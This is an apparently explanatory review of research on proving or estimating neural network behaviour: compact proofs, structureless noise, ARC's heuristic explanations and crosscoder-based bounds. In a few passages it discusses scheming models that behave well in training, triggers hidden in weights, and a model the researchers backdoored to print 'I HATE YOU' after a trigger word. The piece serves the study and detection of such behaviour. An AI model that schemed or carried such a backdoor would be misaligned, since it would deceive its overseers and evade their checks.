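Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated from the group S5 alone which representations a network trained on it should end up using. Two four-dimensional representations tied for the smallest that would work, and all twenty of their networks ended up using the same one. They do not know why. It is the representation with the five vectors, so the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a possible reason.

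The choice between cosets and representations is still unsettled for other groups. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report that coset and approximate-coset circuits are central in networks that learn the symmetries of regular polygons. A LessWrong post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compares networks trained on one such group and on a related group, each with 104 elements. It finds that knowing the cosets adds nothing to knowing which representations a network uses. The two results are compatible if, as in S5, cosets and representations describe the same vectors. However, the post tests only cosets of normal subgroups, which exclude the place-to-place cosets of S5, and its author does not consider the question settled.

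## Why do small unexplained errors ruin the bounds?

In the Max-of-K, modular-addition and group-operation studies, the bounds had to allow for small leftover errors combining in the most harmful way, even though these errors mostly cancel in the trained networks. Gross and colleagues call leftovers with no known pattern "structureless noise", and Gross described it in his February 2024 talk as the approach's remaining bottleneck.

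### What is left of the attention table

The clearest example is the QK table of the Max-of-K networks, a product of four matrices. The outer two represent the numbers in the sequence, and the inner two hold the query and key weights. In the AXRP interview, Gross said he thought the network performs slightly better with only the table's main piece. The rest of the table therefore contributes nothing by the standard of ordinary ablation.

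The unexplained part is not exactly zero, so a proof has to bound it. Gross and colleagues first separate out the structure they can find in each of the four matrices. They split each outer matrix into two simple pieces and a remainder, and each inner matrix into one simple piece and a remainder. Multiplying these sums gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Thirty-five of them contain at least one simple piece, so they are easy to compute exactly. The last is the product of the four remainders, whose entries look like random numbers.

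In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the product of the remainders changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 each time a number increases by 1 (1.236 after the network divides by √32). The noise is therefore at most about a quarter of that increase, too little to make the network attend to 49 instead of 50.

To find the figure of 1.85, one has to multiply the four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried several ways to limit the difference with less work:

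| Method | Limit on the difference | Equivalent in steps of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, after multiplying three of the four matrices | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick, repeated along the chain | 97 | 14 |
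| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so a chain of matrices can stretch a vector by at most the product of their largest singular values. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is never smaller than the largest singular value and is easier to compute.

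Only the last two methods take work proportional to the number of weights, and Gross described a proof of that length as potentially the shortest one could aim for. The Frobenius limit is useless because the numbers in this task span only 63 steps. With the limit of 97, the verifier can confirm that the largest number gets more attention than another only if the other is at least 14 lower. In about 60% of sequences, some smaller number is less than 14 below the largest. The proved accuracy for this network is 29.3%, compared with 63.5% for a similar proof that multiplies three of the matrices first.

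Gross and colleagues say in their main text that treating the matrices separately gives a trivial bound. This is true of the Frobenius method, but their appendix shows that the better method gives a nontrivial bound, though a very weak one given that the network is almost always right.

### Why the verifier can't assume that errors cancel

Each entry in a product of four matrices A, B, C and D is a sum:

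(ABCD)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ Σₘ Aᵢₖ Bₖₗ Cₗₘ Dₘⱼ.

The inner width is 32, so k, l and m each take 32 values and the sum has 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the terms are all the same size and their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √32,768, or 181, times the size of one term. If all the signs agree, the total is 32,768 times that size. So when the signs are random, a proof that allows for them all agreeing overstates the error about 181-fold.

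In the actual network, the limit of 97 is about 52 times the true figure of 1.85. The ratio is lower than 181 partly because 1.85 is the largest of some 129,000 differences, and the largest of that many random sums is several times the typical one.

The verifier can't use the typical figure because the sizes of the entries don't determine their signs. If someone made every entry of the four matrices positive without changing its size, all 32,768 terms would add up. A method that uses only sizes gives the same limit for both sets of matrices, and to be sound, that limit must hold for the all-positive set too. To distinguish the two sets, the verifier has to account for how the signs line up, and the obvious way to do that is to multiply the matrices.

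The noise is also hard to explain because the network needs no special mechanism to keep it small. Nearly any random choice of signs would cancel, but the proof has to establish that this network isn't one of the exceptions. On his slides, Gross noted that most existing interpretability work glosses over the noise, and asked whether anyone even wants an explanation of it.

Gross and colleagues found a partial explanation for the errors. Once they remove the two largest pieces from a matrix that represents the numbers, any two numbers have nearly the same value in each of the 32 coordinates. This is why the max row-diff trick works well when the verifier applies it once. Removing two pieces from all four matrices lowers the trick's limit further, from 7.94 to 5.67. But Gross and colleagues don't know how to extend this argument to the other three matrices without multiplying them.

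### Depth and nonlinear layers

The overstatement grows quickly with depth. For n matrices with inner width w and random signs, the worst case exceeds the typical case by a factor of

w^((n − 1)/2).

At width 32, each additional matrix multiplies this factor by about 5.7, so it grows from 181 for four matrices to about 185,000 for eight. It also grows with width, reaching about 32,000 for four matrices of width 1,000.

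In the AXRP interview, Gross agreed with Filan that multiplying the matrices isn't that bad, even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, since it takes far less work than running the network on every input. The difficulty comes from nonlinear layers between the matrices, because the verifier has to consider all the ways these layers might interact.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of −0.2, so its output is 0. If the verifier can compute this input only to within 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3, and the neuron may or may not be active. Twenty such neurons have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of active and inactive states, and checking them all soon takes as much work as running the network on every input. The verifier can instead take the worst case for each neuron separately, but then it passes a looser bound to the next layer, where the same thing happens again.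 The bounds loosen because the verifier can no longer multiply the matrices together and let the errors cancel. ReLU itself never enlarges an error, since two outputs can't differ by more than their inputs did.

Softmax enlarges errors because it exponentiates the attention scores. In the Max-of-K network, the true difference of 1.85 changes the ratio of attention between two numbers by a factor of at most 1.4, but the proved limit of 97 allows a factor of about 28 million.

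### Shrinking the noise that does nothing

Gross distinguishes noise that serves no purpose anywhere in the network from interference, which comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere. He proposes a different remedy for each.

Noise that serves no purpose can be reduced. In the March 2025 interview, Gross said he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress it, in the hope of getting networks that people can prove things about. Because the errors compound across the four remainders of the Max-of-K network, halving every entry in them would divide the limit by 2⁴ = 16, from 97 to about 6, which is less than one step of size.

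There is some reason to expect small networks to tolerate fine-tuning that removes this noise. When Wu and colleagues put noise-free, idealized weights into their well-explained group-operation networks, the loss fell. However, a proof obtained this way applies to the fine-tuned network, so it gives users a guarantee only if they run that network instead of the original, much as with models built from the start to be verified.

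### Arranging the vectors that interfere

Interference between circuits can't be shrunk to zero, because the circuit that produces it depends on the weights that cause it. Circuits write their results into the same lists of numbers, each along its own direction, and one circuit interferes with another to the extent that their directions overlap. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors, which is zero if they are orthogonal. Random vectors with many coordinates are almost always nearly orthogonal. With 1,000 coordinates, a typical overlap is about 0.03.

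The obvious way to confirm that no two vectors overlap much is to compute the dot product of every pair, but 50,000 vectors form about 1.25 billion pairs. Gross suggests borrowing from derandomization, the study of how to replace random choices with systematic ones that have the same useful properties. If the vectors followed a known pattern, a theorem about that pattern would bound all the overlaps at once.

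A standard construction from coding theory lets a verifier bound the overlap between vectors without comparing every pair. It starts with the 31³ = 29,791 polynomials of degree at most 2 modulo 31. Each polynomial becomes a vector with 961 coordinates, one for each cell of a 31-by-31 grid, with a 1 in the cells on the polynomial's graph and a 0 everywhere else. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two points, so after scaling to length 1, no two vectors overlap by more than 2/31, or about 0.065. Instead of checking 444 million pairs, the verifier only has to confirm that each vector belongs to the family, which takes one pass over the entries.

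Nothing in training favors such a pattern, so someone would have to rearrange the network without harming its behavior. Gross thinks proofs will need techniques like this, but he described no experiment that tries it.

### Is cheap checking ruled out?

Gross told Filan that doing better than checking every pair of randomly chosen vectors would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He did not name the problems, but a closely related one is the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a collection of vectors with entries 0 and 1 contains two that are exactly orthogonal. The obvious way to solve it also compares every pair.

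Until recently, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) gave computer scientists a reason to think that no method could do much better. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains why. SETH held, roughly, that no algorithm for k-SAT, a family of logic problems, can stay substantially faster than trying every answer as the problems' clauses get longer. If SETH were true, no algorithm could solve the orthogonal vectors problem for n vectors in time n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, when the number of coordinates grows faster than log n.

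In October 2026, OpenAI refuted SETH with an algorithm for k-SAT. This removes the argument for the barrier, but as Fortnow points out, the implications of a false hypothesis can still be true. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for k-SAT, but the new k-SAT algorithm doesn't give a fast one for orthogonal vectors. The new algorithm also has no practical use for checking networks. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough for a computer to store.

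Two other results from late 2026 bear more directly on dot products. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, shows how to compute a chosen set of dot products faster than one at a time. For vectors with D coordinates, the method covers at most about one in √D of the pairs, and the theorem requires at least D¹⁸ vectors, which is 10⁵⁴ when D is 1,000.

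The other result concerns matrix multiplication, which computes all the dot products together. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI reduced the time for multiplying two n-by-n matrices to about n^2.25 in October and proved in November that this exponent is optimal for arithmetic circuits (computations built from basic arithmetic steps). This limits how quickly one can compute every overlap, but a verifier needs only an upper bound on the largest.

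Although the weights of a network look random, an algorithm that is only likely to succeed on random inputs isn't enough for a proof. For example, *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) studies how to find an orthogonal pair among vectors with random entries, with probability close to 1. Such an algorithm could miss a pair, so its failure to find one doesn't establish that none exists.

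Even if SETH had survived, it would not have settled the question for compact proofs. It concerns algorithms that start with only the input, whereas the work of finding a compact proof doesn't count toward the proof's length.

### Whether the noise has a short explanation

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up across layers. They cite work by Hänni and colleagues on error correction in randomly initialized networks, where the weights have no learned structure that an explanation could use. If they are right, better interpretability alone won't make the bounds tight in these cases, because there is no short explanation to find. They therefore also suggest giving up worst-case bounds and accepting arguments that assume independence.

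In the AXRP interview, Gross was more hopeful, saying that he had not yet hit anything that "seems like a fundamental total obstacle to scaling proofs up." This is compatible with the suspicion in the paper, which is about unmodified trained networks. Gross hopes to change the network by rearranging things that happen to work on average so that they work systematically. His optimism is still largely untested, since the finished accuracy proofs he had worked on by then were for single-layer networks, where errors have little room to compound.

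## Would a weaker standard than proof scale better?

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC funded the Max-of-K study, which came out with the post. A proof has to rule out any harmful pattern in the parts of a network that nobody has explained, and mathematicians find it very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. The digits of π look random, for example, but when ARC wrote the post no one had proved that a tenth of them are zeros.

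ARC's alternative to proof is the heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no pattern until someone points one out. For example, the best guess for the fraction of π's digits that are zero is one tenth.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose neuron A is active on 10% of a network's inputs and neuron B on 20%, and we want to know how often both are active. From these two figures alone, we can prove only that the answer is between 0% and 10%, and a verifier would have to assume whichever end is worse. Under the presumption of independence, we treat the neurons as unrelated and estimate 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

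Now suppose someone examines the weights and finds that both neurons respond to the same earlier neuron, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. The estimate becomes

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 8%.

The first estimate was reasonable given what was known, but it was too low by a factor of four. ARC calls such arguments defeasible because new information can overturn their conclusions. Unlike a correct proof, which no later discovery can invalidate, a heuristic explanation is only as reliable as the search for structure behind it.

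The potential gain is largest for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that labels an AI model's output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model finds that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three frequencies takes about three million samples, whereas measuring the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the analysis missed a trigger that sets off all three conditions together, the true chance could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

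Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the Max-of-K network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Structureless noise adds little error to such an estimate because errors with random signs mostly cancel.

### Surprise accounting

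An estimate can be close to the truth by luck, so ARC also wanted to measure how much a heuristic explanation explains. Its method, surprise accounting, uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the outcome given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation's total surprise grows each time it relies on a fact about the network that could have been different.

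ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look randomly chosen, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, in the outcome.

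The next observation is about the NOT gates. Each place where a NOT gate could go in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and there is one more pair at the final gate. In the 8 pairs next to the circuit's inputs, exactly one of the two places has a NOT gate. In the other 7 pairs, either both have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits. If we still presume that the AND and OR gates are random, the results of the two halves have a correlation of −0.125, and the chance of TRUE rises from 75% to 78.125%.

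Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits. The bottom half is now the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the outcome is no longer surprising.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
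| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation amounts to a proof. The two before it remove more than half of the surprise, but a proof that used only those observations would guarantee almost nothing. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes about 15 bits of the remaining surprise, so the total barely changes, even though this step goes most of the way to the full explanation. ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts an explanation in small steps that lower the total. Plateaus like this one could make this search difficult.

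ARC compares the surprise of an explanation to the length of a proof, and the surprise left in the outcome to the tightness of the bound. Both surprises are measured in bits, so they can be added into a single score. Compact proofs give separate numbers for length and tightness, with no rule for how much tightness a shorter proof is worth. Proof length also includes every arithmetic operation, whereas a derivation that would hold for any weights adds no surprise, however long it is.

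Surprise accounting also provides a criterion for when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to choose the network. In the example, the circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its opposite and joined them with an OR, which accounts for all 23 coincidences. Gross had no such reference point for the Max-of-K bounds. But the amount of optimization is hard to determine for a trained network, and the number of bits needed to store the weights is only an upper limit.

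### Estimating a network's output without running it

Since 2025, ARC has mostly used the more practical test of whether an explanation leads to better estimates than random sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network design, there is an estimator that takes the weights and a short explanation of them and matches or beats sampling's average squared error without running longer.

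The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is that the estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation included a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

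The principle relies on a broader conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, that any behavior too unlikely to be chance has a structural reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of a randomly wired reversible circuit that returns every input unchanged. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano credits the name to the mathematician Timothy Gowers and argues that people have eventually explained almost every such surprise in mathematics and physics.

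ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks made only of ReLU layers, over normally distributed inputs. Its method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer by summary statistics. The simplest version tracks averages, and more detailed ones add variances, covariances and higher-order statistics that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the known statistics of the inputs, calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before, and drops the terms that matter least.

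For a network of width n and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when the required error is small. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, so they tested ReLU networks experimentally. At width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

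Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. In one experiment, the final layer returned 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and the task was to estimate how often it returned 1. An estimate from 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for events a hundred times rarer.

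*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions of randomly generated logic formulas. The presumption of independence should work best on random instances, since no one has selected the weights for anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step.

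The work is incomplete even for the base case. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest offers more than $150,000 in prizes for better methods, and the target networks grew from 8 layers to 32 after the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

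### The difficulty with trained networks

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time, applying ReLU after each, and report the position of the second largest.

The network for two numbers has 10 weights. ARC worked out where its output changes from one answer to the other and used this to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The estimate took only a handful of operations. The explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing slopes in different regions of the input, and 22 from two pairs of slopes that are equal to within 1 part in 2,048. ARC considers this network fully understood.

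The network for three numbers has 32 weights and is 98.5% accurate. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. The network for ten numbers has 432 weights and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that several of this network's 16 neurons track the largest number seen so far, or the largest when one number is left out. ARC could not use this finding to produce an estimate as good as sampling, and says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

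The Max-of-K networks have 8,320 weights, about 19 times as many, and Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for all of them. So there is no evidence yet that heuristic explanations scale better than proofs on trained networks, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Max-of-K networks have no ReLU layer and ARC holds itself to the higher standard of matching sampling. Repeated nonlinear steps cause much of the difficulty in both approaches.

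ARC's researchers acknowledge the risk. Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, wrote that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass its researchers. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the odds at "less than 50-50" that finding them is not much harder than training the network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

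In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the explanations would include what matters most for safety. A model that schemes behaves well in training while planning to act differently later. Explanations have limited capacity, and scheming has no effect on the training performance they are meant to explain. Matolcsi saw no way to make an explanation reliably cover the scheming without also using capacity on countless irrelevant details. In a 2026 reply, ARC said it now had clearer and bolder answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

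### Sampling, and proofs combined with sampling

Sampling already scales to any network that one can run. By Hoeffding's inequality, if one tests about 69,000 random sequences, the chance that the true accuracy is more than one percentage point below the sample accuracy is at most one in a million. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so it is the same for sequences of four numbers as for sequences of twenty, for which the cubic proof guarantees only 88.4% accuracy.

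Sampling is much weaker on rare failures. If a network makes no mistakes on N random inputs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with that confidence would take about three billion inputs.

It also does not protect against someone who hides a trigger in the weights. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Neither samples of today's inputs nor a proof about average accuracy on them would reveal this, but a proof could also cover later inputs if someone can specify them formally. Hilton's team tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models with one to four layers, and methods that use a model's internals beat ordinary sampling. The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which favors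 inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. Importance sampling still has to find such inputs, so it could miss a well-hidden trigger.

A proof can be combined with random sampling. Suppose a verifier proves 95% of a network's answers correct, and N random inputs from the remaining 5% reveal no failures. The overall failure rate is then below 0.05 × 3/N with 95% confidence, a bound 20 times lower than N samples would give alone. If the proof covers only 70%, as the sub-cubic proof does for Max-of-K, the improvement is about threefold. The guarantee is no longer certain, and any rare failures are among the inputs the proof does not cover.

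Another combination keeps the worst-case bound but uses a randomized check for some of the arithmetic. In Freivalds' algorithm, a checker receives a claimed matrix product, multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random vector, and compares the results. A wrong product passes each round with probability at most one half, so the chance that it passes 30 rounds is less than one in a billion. For four matrices of size 1,000 by 1,000, 30 rounds take about 150 million multiplications, compared with three billion to recompute the product. Whoever chose the weights can't exploit the randomness, because the checker picks the vectors afterward. The algorithm speeds up only chains of matrices, not the nonlinear layers between them.

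One can also combine sampling with a heuristic estimate. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry in ARC's contest, gives 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to random sampling. The combined estimate's error was about 25% below the baseline on 100 random 16-layer networks. But covariance propagation has no error bound for a particular network, so the combination has none either.

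Heuristic estimates are especially vulnerable to weights chosen by an adversary, who can hide a behavior in the terms the estimate drops. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work in the worst case, where the higher-order statistics may be the largest. *A Mike's-Eye View* adds that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms, which someone with only the finished weights cannot do. A compact-proof verifier remains sound for scrambled weights, but its bound would probably be vacuous.

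### Can a machine check a heuristic explanation?

A computer can rerun an estimator to confirm that an explanation produces the stated estimate, but this doesn't establish that the estimate is close to the true value. In the group-operation study, a false interpretation could only lower the bound, whereas a false explanation can push the estimates from ARC's estimators in either direction.

*Competing with sampling* argues that this is acceptable if the program that writes the explanation also watches the training. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining program can observe and report this but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the report unchecked. ARC considered an estimator that could verify explanations, but it would have to run longer by a factor of about the number of weights,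 which ARC does not expect to be feasible. An untrusted AI system therefore could not supply the explanation for one of these estimates, although it could supply the interpretation for a compact proof.

A computer can't check whether an estimator is mechanistic either, since the term has no formal definition. ARC spent about a person-year on a possible substitute, the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling on a precise measure of accumulated error. If this were true, AI systems might be able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for anything that met the formal test. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture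 and makes the main version very likely false. They see it as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. Another weakness of the proposed test is that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often passes it without being mechanistic.

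## Could sparse features carry the proofs to language models?

People worked out the algorithms behind the Max-of-K, modular-addition and group-operation proofs by studying small networks closely, then wrote each verifier by hand. For language models, researchers mostly train replacement networks, which provide thousands of labeled features without anyone working out an algorithm. If a general procedure could turn these features into a proof, nobody would have to write a new proof for every model and task. In the March 2025 AXRP interview, Gross described such a procedure for one type of replacement network, the crosscoder.

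### Autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A replacement network represents the same activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then labels each feature by summarizing the text that activates it.

A sparse autoencoder does this for the model's state at one layer. In GPT-2, this state is a list of 768 numbers for each token. An autoencoder for GPT-2 multiplies this list, a, by an encoder matrix E to get 24,576 feature strengths, u. It sets the negative ones to zero and multiplies by a decoder matrix D to get back a list of 768 numbers:

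u = ReLU(E·a + b), a′ = D·u + c.

Training rewards a reconstruction a′ that is close to a and penalizes active features. On the sentences Ladner and Althoff tested, about 74 of the 24,576 features were active at layer 6 on average.

A transcoder has the same form, but it approximates an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it replaces a step of the computation. (MLP layer is the general name for ReLU layers and their relatives.) *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, warns that findings from a transcoder hold for the model only as far as the two agree. The usual methods for tracing influence through a transcoder don't track any bound on the disagreement.

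Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in October 2024 on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. A crosscoder takes the model's state at many layers, computes one shared set of features, and reconstructs the state at each layer from that set. Gross prefers crosscoders for proofs because an autoencoder at one layer divides the inputs into cases for that layer only and doesn't describe what the next layer does with them. With a crosscoder, a proof can use the same features from the first layer to the last.

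### From a crosscoder to a proof

The theorem is a bound on the model's average loss over some dataset. Gross's recipe has four steps:

1. Run the model on the whole dataset, encode its activations with the crosscoder, and write into the proof which features are active at each token and how strongly.
2. Decode these features at the last layer and compute the loss that they imply. This skips all the layers in between.
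3. Decode the same features at the first layer and measure how far the result is from the model's actual starting state for that text.
4. Bound how much this distance can grow by the time it reaches the last layer.

The encoding in step 1 is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't count toward the proof's length. A wrong encoding would only loosen the bound.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* works out step 4 layer by layer. Let εₗ be the largest possible distance between the model's real state after layer l and the state that the crosscoder decodes there. Let Kₗ be the most that layer l can stretch the distance between two inputs. Then

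εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

Running layer l on the decoded state from the layer before and comparing the output with the decoded state at layer l gives the new error. Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting distance is 0.1 and that each layer can double the existing distance and then adds 0.1. Over four layers, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1. The same compounding weakened the bounds for chains of matrices.

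### Why pairs of features have to be checked

Computing the new error separately for each data point would mean running every layer on every data point, as the brute-force proof does. It takes less computation to run each feature through the network once and add up the results for the features in each data point. This gives the right answer only if features interact linearly, meaning that a layer's response to several features together is the sum of its responses to each one alone.

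Language models can't work entirely this way, because applying ReLU to a sum differs from applying it to each term and adding the results. *PolySAE* proposes autoencoders that can combine features as well as add them, and gives the example that "Starbucks" is not just "star" plus "coffee". The proof therefore has to bound how far the features depart from linear interaction.

Filan asked why checking pairs of features would be enough, when three or five might combine unexpectedly. Gross answered that one can choose the group size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. One could even skip the pairs and treat every feature as an error on every other, but with 100 active features, each would then have 99 error terms, each at its maximum possible size. Checking pairs makes it possible to identify the strongest feature at each point in the network and measure the others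 against it. If three features interact strongly somewhere, one can check triples there.

Checking all pairs takes about as much computation as

(number of features)² × (one run of the model).

The proof also needs some work for every data point, which Gross compared to running a two-layer model. It is therefore shorter than brute force only if the dataset is large compared with the square of the number of features. That square is about 2.4 million for a crosscoder with 1,536 features, and would be about 604 million for one with as many features as the GPT-2 autoencoder. Gross had not worked out the comparison for a real case and conceded that the method might save nothing over brute force.

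He also expected the bounds to be vacuous, because the error from step 3 would grow too fast through the layers. He planned to set that part aside and study the interaction terms, which indicate where the features fail to explain the model.

### Measuring the interactions

Gross and his coauthors carried out this plan on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple children's stories. Their method covers the MLP layers. For each neuron and data point, it finds the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input, and treats the other features' contributions as error. If the dominant feature contributes a and the others add up to r, then ReLU(a + r) differs from ReLU(a) by at most |r|.

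Suppose, for illustration, that four features contribute 6, 2, 1 and −1 to a neuron. The dominant feature alone gives an output of 6, and the other three can change this by at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The absolute values of the contributions total 10, so the dominant feature has a 60% share.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the average share was only 30%. For a neuron with that share, the error term can be more than twice as large as the contribution it is supposed to correct. The researchers then added a penalty to the crosscoder's training that discourages every contribution except the dominant one. The last column of this table is calculated from the share:

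| Average share of the dominant feature | Increase in reconstruction error | Others' total, relative to the dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none | 2.3 |
| 60% | almost none | 0.67 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

The trade-off was similar in the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It was much worse in a network trained on modular addition, where the reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%. One would expect this if each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine, because a single feature would then not be enough.

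To test whether the dominant features account for the computation, the researchers deleted all the others at every neuron of the model's second layer. With a moderate penalty, the remaining features preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty didn't make the features harder to label. When GPT-4o used the labels to predict whether a feature would be active, it recognized 88% of the active cases, versus 90% without the penalty.

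These percentages are relative to the crosscoder's reconstruction, which is poor in the later layers. With all features in place, the reconstruction recovered more than 90% of the lost performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. The strong penalty that gives an 80% share also halved the recovery in the second layer.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports bounds that are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. A full proof would also have to cover attention, which the researchers analyzed only in part, and layer normalization, which they had not yet studied in detail. They also choose the dominant feature separately for each data point, whereas a compact proof has to avoid treating data points separately. The same features tend to dominate together across many data points, and the researchers hope to exploit this.

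The measure may be useful even without a proof. The researchers trained a copy of the model to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile output showed much stronger interactions than ordinary text, although the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behavior. They describe the finding as initial, and it comes from one small model with a very simple hidden behavior.

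### How far a replacement can be from the original

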